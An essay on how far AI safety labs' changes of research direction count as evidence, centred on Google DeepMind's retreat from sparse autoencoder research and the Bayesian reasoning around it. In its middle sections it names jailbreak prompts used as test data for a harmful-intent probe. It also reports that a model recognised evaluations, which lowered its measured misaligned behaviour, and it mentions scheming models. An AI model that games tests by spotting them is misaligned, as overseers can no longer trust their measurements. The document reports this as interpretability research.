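# When leading AI labs change research direction: evidence or herding?

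## What a research redirection is and why outsiders watch for it

AI safety research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they don't. Universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies do some of it, as do safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Occasionally one of these company teams announces a change of direction, in which it drops, cuts back or takes up a line of work.

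When a leading laboratory gives up a method, people elsewhere who fund or study it have to decide whether to follow. A grantmaker may be reviewing proposals that build on the method, and a doctoral student may be a year into a thesis on it. Neither can see most of what the laboratory's researchers saw. Following makes sense if those researchers learned something about the method that holds for everyone, but it is a mistake if they left for reasons of their own, such as a new company priority or a better idea that only they are equipped to pursue. If everyone follows without checking, a field can abandon a good method on one team's judgement.

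A *research agenda* is a line of work with a shared goal and methods that several groups pursue over years. A *leader* is a laboratory or researcher whose choices many others watch because of skill, resources or prestige, whether or not the leader wants that role. A *redirection* occurs when a laboratory announces or visibly shows that it is dropping, reducing or adopting an agenda. Examples include a blog post announcing the change, or a team that stops publishing on one topic and starts hiring for another.

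The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside AI models, provides examples of all of these. In April 2024 the team said its two main goals were scaling up a method called the sparse autoencoder and doing more basic science on it. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental research on the method. By December the team had changed direction more broadly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described this change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that researchers can test on today's models.

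### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, its *activations*, which each layer of the network computes from the layer before. Reading these lists one position (one "neuron") at a time works badly, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and two ways around it. Researchers can break the network into better parts and then work out what each part does, as with sparse autoencoders, or they can start from a concept they care about and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it, as with linear probes.

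A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry is a readable concept. Suppose a layer had only three neurons (real ones have thousands), and suppose the dictionary held an entry for French text, (1, 0, 1), an entry for cooking, (0, 2, 1), and a number of others. A French recipe produces the activations (3, 4, 5). The SAE rewrites them like this:

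(3, 4, 5) = 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 2, 1)

French is 3, cooking is 2, and everything else is zero. The third neuron also shows why reading neurons directly is hard, since it goes up for both French and cooking.

Nobody gives the SAE these labels. In a common early version, training simply minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x is the list of activations, the dᵢ are the dictionary entries, and each fᵢ (never negative) is how strongly its entry is active. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets how much that matters. Afterwards people look at the texts on which an entry is active and guess what it stands for. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a sensible guess exists, which is why "in the hope" belongs in the definition.

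A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one labelled property, which they choose themselves. To detect cooking, for example, they collect texts about cooking and texts about other things, run the model on both, and fit one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum is high for cooking and low otherwise. In the toy model, the weights (−1, 0, 1) work. The French recipe scores −3 + 5 = 2 and a French news report, with activations (3, 0, 3), scores 0, so a cut-off at 1 separates them.

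The probe takes little compute, but it only gives information about cooking. An SAE that worked as hoped would also find concepts nobody had thought to label.

### What "dropping an agenda" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different events.

A laboratory may stop both developing and using a method. It may stop trying to improve the method but keep using it, as happens with many successful tools. Scientists run t-tests every day, for example, but very few of them do research on the t-test. The laboratory may move its staff to another agenda because it thinks that agenda better suits their particular skills, and it can do so while still thinking well of the agenda they left. Or it may advise others to leave, which needs more support than a decision about its own team because it is a claim about what outsiders should do.

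In the DeepMind announcement, Smith and colleagues said they had stopped trying to improve SAEs and turned to other projects for the time being, though they kept SAEs as a tool. They said they did not think everyone should stop working on SAEs, but they speculated that the field had over-invested in them, which goes some way towards advising others to leave.

These distinctions are quickly lost in retelling. Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in the newsletter version of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability, which is the whole field. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, they wrote that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach within that field. One team had turned away from one method and planned to continue interpretability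 work by other means, but a funder who read only the newsletter would have thought that a leading laboratory had abandoned the field.

### Evidence and copying

Once it is clear what the laboratory did, there is still the matter of how far it should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason about this, and its simplest form uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

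The odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Say the chance of rain today is 20%, so the odds are 1 to 4. A neighbour walks past with an umbrella. She checks the forecast each morning and carries the umbrella on 80% of days that turn out wet and 20% of days that turn out dry. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. The new odds are (1/4) × 4 = 1, or 1 to 1, so the chance of rain is now 50%. If she carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and seeing her with it would not change the odds, however good she was at reading forecasts.

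A second neighbour comes out, also with an umbrella. If he checked a separate source that is just as reliable, his umbrella multiplies the odds of rain by 4 again, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But if he checked nothing and took an umbrella because he saw hers, he would be carrying it whether or not rain was coming. His likelihood ratio, given hers, is then 1, and the probability of rain stays at 50%.

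Her umbrella was real evidence, and he was reasonable to act on it. But anyone who looks out of the window, sees two umbrellas and counts them as two separate forecasts is making a mistake.

Likewise, a laboratory's departure from a research agenda is evidence against the agenda to the extent that the laboratory was more likely to leave if the agenda was poor than if it was good. When other groups then leave because the laboratory did, their departures add no evidence, although the field appears to outsiders to be reaching a consensus. *Herding* is any convergence of choices that comes from copying rather than from each person's own evidence. It includes the information cascade, in which people rationally copy those before them whatever their own evidence suggests.

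Researchers can also have good reasons to follow a laboratory out of an agenda without learning anything about the agenda's merits. If the laboratory maintained the shared software, or employed the people a student hoped to work with, its exit makes the work harder for those who stay. A student who switches for these reasons may be choosing well, but the switch isn't evidence about whether the method works.

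### Why laboratories' choices carry weight outside them

Outsiders watch for redirections partly because laboratories have evidence that others lack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Independent researchers can't afford to replicate such work. The companies also have internal systems more capable than any they have released, so their safety teams can try a method on models that no outsider has used.

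Outsiders also see little of the labs' work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party evaluators had rarely if ever received training data, access to model internals or even basic documentation of how a company trained its model. Developers decided how much access to give them. Government institutes in the US and UK have had deeper access than most for testing models before release.

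Labs also have results that never become papers. Smith and colleagues had findings that they did not consider a good fit for a paper, and published them informally as a set of snippets because they thought others might benefit. Other teams probably have similar findings that they never write up. All of this is *private information*, meaning what a leader knows and outsiders do not, and it is the best reason to take a redirection seriously.

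Labs have more private information about some agendas than others, though. The DeepMind team ran its probing experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, so a university group could repeat them. Exclusive access to frontier models therefore explains less of the lab's authority on SAEs than it would on, say, a method of supervising an unreleased system.

Laboratories also influence outsiders through jobs and prestige, and would do so even if they knew nothing special. Akash observed some years ago, in *Akash's Shortform*, that a large fraction of people entering AI safety hope to work at a laboratory for the impact, salary and standing. He worried that these people hold back from criticising laboratories. The same hope plausibly affects what they work on, since experience with a laboratory's current methods is an obvious thing to put in an application.

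One participant in the field went further in a 2026 post on informal leadership, arguing that AI safety no longer has any recognised leader, but that people still want what leaders provide, such as overall direction and someone to take final responsibility, so informal leadership fills the gap. The author attributed this leadership to Anthropic, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), and a network of researchers around a centre called Constellation. In the author's view, research that Anthropic does or endorses becomes popular, and having turned down a job there to do something else serves as a sign of legitimacy.

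The author acknowledged that these groups had earned much of their influence by doing good work, and did not allege a conspiracy. The complaint, adapted from the feminist writer Jo Freeman, was that such influence is hard to see and unaccountable, and that a community cannot take back power it never formally granted.

These are one person's observations, and no count of papers or projects supports the claim about Anthropic. Topics that Anthropic takes up might become popular because it chooses well and others independently agree, or because others copy it, and a count wouldn't show which. DeepMind's 2024 update shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The team credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration for the format of its write-up, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic also influenced its choice of topic.

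The same author's second claim, that Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's funding, is easier to check. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running tally of grantmakers, lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million for 2025. That is 72% of the roughly $566 million total for all funders with a figure for that year. For 2026, the tally lists an expected $1 billion out of roughly $1.85 billion, or 54%.

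Those numbers are rough. Manifund warns that many are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, first when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one spends it. The $409 million also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks alongside the main AI fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Using that figure lowers the share only to 69%, so the claim holds for philanthropy. It may not hold for all spending on AI safety, because the tally leaves out what laboratories spend on their own teams.

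Much of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 is due to a newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its $250 million is the second-largest entry for that year. As of 1 November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without the foundation's entry, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

Coefficient Giving's influence probably exceeds its share of the field's philanthropy, because it also advises other donors. Its staff mention dozens of them in the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A funder of that size can turn one laboratory's redirection into a change across the field by agreeing with it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes its own portion of the field's philanthropy as "concentrated" and asks other donors to correct its blind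 spots. It gives the example of technical safety research, where it had been slow to act on its own view that progress in AI was making such research more valuable. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants there.

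## What Google DeepMind announced about sparse autoencoders, and on what evidence

By early 2025 the DeepMind team had put much of its effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so there is nothing to check an SAE's dictionary against. The dictionaries clearly captured something, since their entries showed far more structure than chance would produce, but they also had known faults. Weak activations of an entry often had no clear meaning, and an entry for a broad concept sometimes failed to activate because a narrower entry activated instead (*feature absorption*).

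Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs indirectly. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already let researchers do something new. So they compared SAEs with ordinary methods on a *downstream task*, meaning a task people can state without mentioning interpretability.

### The harmful-intent experiment

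The task was to detect when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful, even if the request includes a *jailbreak*, text added to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The label depends only on what the user wants, not on whether the jailbreak works.

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a detector has to work on prompts unlike those in its training data (*out-of-distribution* prompts). The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these prompts. An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on every neuron, which gives it many ways to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. If the harmful examples happened to end in brackets more often, it might learn to detect brackets. A probe that can use only a few readable SAE concepts should be less likely to make that kind of mistake.

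To test this, the team built the familiar and unfamiliar prompts from different sources. It also added some harmless prompts that look harmful by asking the model to do something innocent with a harmful text, such as counting its words.

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
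| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, a prompt known as "AIM", a string of text found by automated search | Two others, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Innocent uses of a harmful text | Count its words, ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, find synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the probes read its activations at layer 20. The team compared two main kinds of probe. The ordinary one, which they called *dense*, computes a score from the whole list of activations x:

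score = b + w · x

The SAE version computes its score from at most k dictionary entries, where S is the set of chosen entries and fᵢ is how strongly entry i is active:

score = b + Σ wᵢfᵢ, for i in S

Researchers call these entries *latents*, and this kind of probe *k-sparse*.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

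The SAE probes did worse than the dense probe. A probe on the single best latent failed to fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on the validation set, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting the dense probe to overfit.

The SAEs may have trailed the dense probe because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversations. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap, and retraining them from scratch on chat data did no better. Resetting some of the latents before finetuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the data.

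Another test bears on why the SAE probes failed. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so the activations are really

x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + e

where the dᵢ are the dictionary entries and e is whatever the SAE failed to capture. The team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction alone. Its score is w · Σ fᵢdᵢ, which equals Σ (w · dᵢ)fᵢ, so this probe can draw on every latent at once and misses only e. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost about 0.001 on the training set and 0.002 on the test set from the same distribution, but 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. With the finetuned SAEs the last figure was 0.039. So the SAEs were throwing away information that mattered little on familiar prompts and more on new ones.

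Two features of the experiment made it hard for SAEs to look good. First, the dense probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could match it but not beat it by a visible margin.

The second is that the team had used the SAEs to clean the data. When they looked for latents that separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the best was a latent for question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions and only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before running the comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned them and done worse on new prompts. The team thought they might have found the same problems without SAEs, given more time.

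Smith and colleagues were unsure why the SAEs fell short, but guessed that several causes contributed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a good 20-latent probe. The SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Better training might fix those flaws in the dictionary, but it can't reduce harmful intent to a few concepts if it is more complex than that.

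### The other results the team relied on

The team called its probing results disheartening, "but not enough to pivot on their own." It also relied on three other projects, which covered probing, unlearning and steering.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets and under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues report that SAE probes rarely beat the baselines, though they had an advantage when the labels were highly corrupted and possibly when data was scarce. Occasional wins are of little use if nobody can predict them, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs improve ensembles of other methods. They found no way of adding SAEs that consistently beat ensembles built from the baselines alone. SAEs had also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple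 methods achieved similar results.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described these SAE results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before.

The second project was about *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used two small Gemma models and a set of biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Setting a biology-related latent to zero had no useful effect, but setting it to a negative value made the model unable to answer some of the questions, with little damage outside biology. When they intervened on several latents to remove several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method. They concluded that either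 SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before SAEs could compete.

*Steering* means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, includes tasks in which a model must follow an instruction while working in a concept that may not fit it. Simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did in this benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen later brought SAEs close to the benchmark's reference finetuning method in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) by using supervision to select and label the latents.

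Other evidence was mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes, but researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues suspected that this advantage came from how the Anthropic study combined information across a whole prompt. They also knew of some tasks where SAEs had beaten well-chosen baselines, but thought most were niche or contrived. One involved recognising regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use, which are a very clear-cut concept.

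The lack of successes swayed the team. They granted that no single failure was strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. But they argued that many people had been looking, and if SAEs were a big step forward, someone should have found a convincing task on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how widely people had searched, and some people took part in more than one search. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing paper, which Nanda supervised through a mentoring scheme. Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper. All three also signed the March post, so the team contributed to three of the four main negative results.

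Each experiment could still have come out the other way, so each result is evidence about its own task. But suppose, for illustration, that each failure is twice as likely if SAEs are not a breakthrough as if they are. Four independent failures would then multiply the odds against a breakthrough by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the people choosing the tasks shared a blind spot about where SAEs help, the multiplier would be smaller, because one mistake could explain several of the failures.

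### What the team concluded

The announcement was more limited than the evidence might suggest. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs and their close relatives were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and "plausibly never will be". But they didn't call SAEs useless or commit to giving them up. They expected SAEs to remain helpful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained model failures before anyone has a hypothesis.

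The team also described SAE research it would still like to see. It wanted more work on why SAEs fail at downstream tasks and less on the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few latents, which a large part of the field had been trying to improve. It pointed to *Matryoshka SAEs*, a small change to the training objective that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially, and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

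The team could imagine returning to sparse autoencoder research if somebody made significant progress on the core problems, or if it found an especially important and tractable direction. Meanwhile, it planned to study how models change during training, models built to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

The team's reasons are more useful to outsiders than its decision, because the team described its method in enough detail for others to dispute it.

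### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probing experiment did not test the main claims made for SAEs. Nanda had said that people initially hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent each one crisply, and break activations down completely. He thought the probing work tested the last two hopes, and that SAEs still looked promising for finding unexpected concepts.

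Marks disagreed. He said that even a perfect SAE, with readable latents and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. Suppose that whether a request is harmful depends on 300 concepts, such as poisons, forged documents and lock-picking. A perfect SAE would have a latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss most of these concepts and do worse than a dense probe because of that limit, even though the SAE had no flaws.

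Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He thought this could have been true and was glad somebody had checked, but he didn't consider it a claim about SAEs. If a plain classifier outperforms a readable one, he argued, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole for this kind of job, rather than of SAEs in particular. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary machine-learning baseline when nobody looks at what it has learned.

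He also thought researchers had chosen poor tasks for testing interpretability. He said a fairer test would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. The training data misleadingly linked profession with gender, so they removed the latents that looked gender-related. They needed no labelled data that separated gender from profession, which few other methods can do without. Marks acknowledged that this evidence had since weakened, because someone found that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

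Nanda replied that the probing result alone hadn't changed his mind. He had also considered several failed applications, recurring faults in SAEs, and the shortage of good successes. He said members of his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved, but he thought it deserved some because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He would have been content if the SAE probes had nearly matched the dense probe, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

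Marks seems right about the sparse probes, and the team partly conceded the point in its March post, writing that, in hindsight, it was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. His objection applies less to the probe on the reconstruction. That probe could use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain why it lost 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAE's output, which counts against the hope of a complete breakdown.

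How much anyone should change their mind also depends on what they had hoped SAEs would do. Marks said he had always treated them as a fancy way of clustering activations, and that a rough understanding might be enough to be useful. He accepted that many others had seen SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and agreed that those people probably did need to change their minds a lot.

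### The December 2025 post

The team explained its broader change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It would replace ambitious reverse-engineering with work on problems that bear directly on the safety of very capable AI, using whatever methods solve them.

The team gave both new opportunities and past disappointments as reasons for changing direction. Models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and recognising when they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training a behaviour into a model, so they could study it while knowing the right answer. Ambitious reverse-engineering had made less progress than the team had hoped, both in its own work and elsewhere. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

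The DeepMind team's leading example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising tests, and when they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team said that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier.

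The team also wrote in the post that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and, in hindsight, thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in how it measured progress. It had mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of latents, or equally accurately with fewer, the two things the training formula rewards. Its results improved on this measure. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable, or what a somewhat smaller error would let people do.

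The team now thought it would have learned much faster from what it called *proxy tasks*. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, similar to a downstream task, that by definition tracks progress towards a larger goal. The team gave the harmful-intent experiment as an example of how it could learn more from such tests. It also credited SAEs with real discoveries, such as latents that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Overall, it considered SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but thought that someone who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for it.

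The team said it was moving away from SAEs because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment." This is a judgement about both the method and how many people should work on it. Someone could accept all the negative results and still think a small SAE programme worth funding, particularly if many others had already stopped working on SAEs.

The post adds little to the evidence from March. The steering case was new, and the team noted one result that favored SAEs, which seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English. Most of the rest is the same team's interpretation of results it already had. The admission of error is still informative, because a team gains little from announcing that it spent a year measuring the wrong thing.

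The team's advice to other researchers was broader in December than in March, when it had mostly suggested which kinds of SAE research to do. It now asked interpretability researchers in universities and companies to adopt its approach. It recommended starting with a goal that matters for safety, finding a proxy task for it, and spending a few days on the simplest methods before building anything complicated. It advised researchers who preferred to follow their curiosity to set a time limit (its own target was two weeks) and then look for a task that could confirm what they had found.

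The team qualified this advice. It wanted more researchers to be pragmatic, but thought some of the field should continue with curiosity-driven science, though its members disagreed about how much. It was still enthusiastic about SAE research with aims such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but noted that plenty of people already worked on this. It also praised a small team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that works in a more exploratory way and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team thought this approach suited people with excellent judgement and early access to new models, and doubted that many of its readers had both.

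The DeepMind team said it had mostly left its own advantages, such as computing power and access to training data, out of its argument. But its praise for Lindsey's team implies that the best way to work depends on what a group has access to, which matters for anyone deciding whether to follow DeepMind.

### Gemma Scope 2

In the same month, the team that had deprioritised SAEs released a very large collection of them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which are the base and chat versions of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three points in the computation, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and some SAEs have a million latents. The release also includes several related tools, some of which combine information from many layers.

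The team acknowledged the apparent conflict in the announcement, but still hoped that the tools would be useful to the community.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic in the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*. They described the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complex behaviour. They were encouraged by the research that their earlier release had made possible and wanted to speed it up. All six of the paper's authors had also signed the March post, which had eight authors. The paper's title page is dated 16 September 2025, so the project was probably under way within months of that post, if not before.

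The two positions are compatible because the team had turned away from improving SAEs but not from using them. DeepMind also has the computing power to supply them to others. McDougall and colleagues noted that comprehensive SAE collections are more expensive to train than probes or steering vectors. Few university groups could train such a collection for a model with 27 billion parameters, but many could use an existing one.

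DeepMind still did some SAE research after March, however, to build a release for other people to use. The new SAEs used a version of the Matryoshka training that the team had praised in March, and a penalty on latents that are active too often, which the team had explored in its March post. McDougall and colleagues also had to invent a new way to initialise the tools that span several layers, because tools initialised from separate SAEs had many latents for the same concept.

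## How much a leader's move reveals

Imagine that Google DeepMind had announced in March 2025 that it was leaving SAE research, and had published nothing else. Outsiders would have had a single observation, the departure itself. How far it should have lowered their opinion of the agenda depends on the likelihood ratio

P(leave | agenda poor) / P(leave | agenda good)

where the bar means "given that", and a good agenda is one on which further work would repay the effort.

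Competent researchers abandon a lot of good work as well as poor work, which limits how much anyone can learn from their departures. People who follow a laboratory out of an agenda usually focus on how likely it was to leave a poor one. But its departure multiplies the odds that the agenda is poor by P(leave | agenda poor) / P(leave | agenda good). No probability exceeds 1, so this ratio can't exceed 1 / P(leave | agenda good). If a laboratory eventually leaves half of its good agendas, its departure can at most double the odds against an agenda, even if it leaves every poor one.

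### Why laboratories leave good agendas

A lab may change direction because it has found something better to do. In December 2025 the DeepMind team wrote that it was much easier to have a large impact by interpreting models that reason at length than by working on SAEs, because fewer people had explored those models. That would have been a reason to move even if SAEs had been doing well.

The team also said it chooses projects partly by asking what it is better placed to do than outsiders, given its computing power and access to frontier models. A team that thinks this way should give up work that a university group could do equally well, so its departure may mean only that the work now requires few enough resources for others to do it.

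A lab may change direction for reasons that have nothing to do with the research. The two people who understood a project best may take jobs elsewhere, or the company may need its interpretability staff to help with a product launch.

Working habits affect the ratio as well. Under its two-week target, the DeepMind team drops a new direction that shows no signs of life. Say that half of good directions show something in two weeks and only 5% of poor ones do. The team then drops 95% of the poor directions and 50% of the good ones, for a ratio of 1.9. The rule may suit a team with more ideas than time, but it makes each departure weak evidence. (DeepMind gave SAEs far longer than two weeks, so its departure from them deserves more weight than this.)

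The ratio also depends on which claim the outsider wants to test. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with SAEs from fixable ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly notes that it can be reasonable to work on a more ambitious future version of SAEs without believing that current ones are great. DeepMind's departure is fairly good evidence that SAEs, as they stood in early 2025, did not beat simpler methods on most tasks, but much weaker evidence that no later version will.

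### Counting the same evidence twice

An outsider might think an agenda has a 40% chance of being good, and that the laboratory would leave with probability 60% if the agenda were poor and 30% if it were good. The likelihood ratio is then 2 against the agenda. Her odds that it is good start at 40 to 60, or 2/3. When the laboratory leaves, she halves them to 1/3, which is a probability of 25%.

Real laboratories often publish some of their reasons. Suppose she reads the laboratory's disappointing experimental results before she hears about the departure. Such results are 1.5 times as likely if the agenda is poor as if it is good, so her odds that the agenda is good fall from 2/3 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

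Then she hears that the laboratory has left. It left partly because of the experiments she has just read, and once she knows they went badly, she should expect it to leave even if the agenda is good. If the probability of leaving after such results is 70% for a poor agenda and 60% for a good one, the departure divides her odds by only 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17. Her odds fall to 8/21, a probability of about 28%. Halving them again would have lowered them too far, to 2/9, or about 18%.

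These figures are easier to check as counts. The table describes 1,000 imaginary agendas that fit all of them, 600 poor and 400 good.

| | Poor agendas | Good agendas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments disappoint, laboratory leaves | 252 | 96 |
| Experiments disappoint, laboratory stays | 108 | 64 |
| Experiments succeed, laboratory leaves | 108 | 24 |
| Experiments succeed, laboratory stays | 132 | 216 |

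The laboratory leaves 480 agendas, of which 120 (25%) are good. It leaves 348 of these after disappointing experiments, and 96 of those 348 (28%) are good.

The figure is higher when the laboratory's mediocre experimental results are known (28%) than when only its departure is known (25%). Someone who hears only that the laboratory has left has to allow for the possibility that it knows something more damning than these results. Learning of the results, which would have made it likely to leave anyway, makes the more damning explanations less probable.

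After successful experiments, however, the laboratory in the table leaves 108 of 240 poor agendas (45%) and 24 of 240 good ones (10%), so it is 4.5 times as likely to leave a poor agenda as a good one. If a laboratory leaves an agenda whose published results look fine, with no reorganisation or other obvious reason, outsiders should suspect that it has seen something they haven't.

A laboratory's decision to stay with an agenda is also evidence. The laboratory stays with 520 agendas, of which 280 (54%) are good. Anyone who would lower their estimate of an agenda when a laboratory leaves should therefore have a somewhat higher estimate while it stays. Many people who react strongly to departures probably forget this.

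When a lab publishes its reasons for changing direction, those reasons generally replace most of the move's weight as evidence. Once an outsider has taken them into account, the move is further evidence only to the extent that it reflects private information. If the lab decided purely on its published results and on matters unrelated to the agenda's quality, such as staffing, its departure adds no evidence about the agenda for someone who has already weighed those results properly.

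DeepMind published many of its reasons, including the harmful-intent experiment and the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. But outsiders lack the team's experience of working with SAEs for more than a year, including small failures that nobody wrote up. Smith and colleagues mention "the general messiness and issues surfaced by the attempts" as part of their case, and a reader can't get much of that from a blog post.

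The team may also be better than its readers at interpreting the same experiments. A funder who can't judge whether a probing experiment was fair learns little from reading it, so they can reasonably give the departure something closer to its full ratio of 2. But they would be counting the same evidence twice if they then treated a colleague's summary of the experiments as fresh evidence.

### Departures and adoptions

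A laboratory's decision to leave a research agenda is often stronger evidence than a decision to adopt one. A laboratory that leaves has usually worked on the agenda, while one that adopts it may have seen little more than the public literature. Leaving can also be difficult, because the laboratory gives up software, training and half-finished projects, and its researchers may have to admit that they were wrong.

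In a simple model, leaving an agenda is stronger evidence that the agenda is poor when the laboratory has more to lose by leaving. Suppose a laboratory's private evidence about an agenda is a score, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for good agendas and 0 for poor ones. A laboratory with nothing to lose might leave whenever the score is below 0.5. It would then leave 69% of poor agendas and 31% of good ones, a ratio of 2.2. A laboratory that would lose a year's work might leave only when the score is below −0.5. It would then leave 31% of poor agendas and 7% of good ones, a ratio of 4.6.

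Google DeepMind was probably closer to the reluctant laboratory, since leaving meant reversing a priority that its team had announced publicly a year earlier.

Published reports on new cancer drugs show a pattern like the one the model predicts. In a comparison cited by the philosopher Alvin Goldman in *Experts* (2001), 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. If companies need worse results before they publish an unfavourable conclusion, such a conclusion is more damaging when it comes from a company. The figures don't prove that companies have this higher threshold, because they may also have sponsored studies of better drugs.

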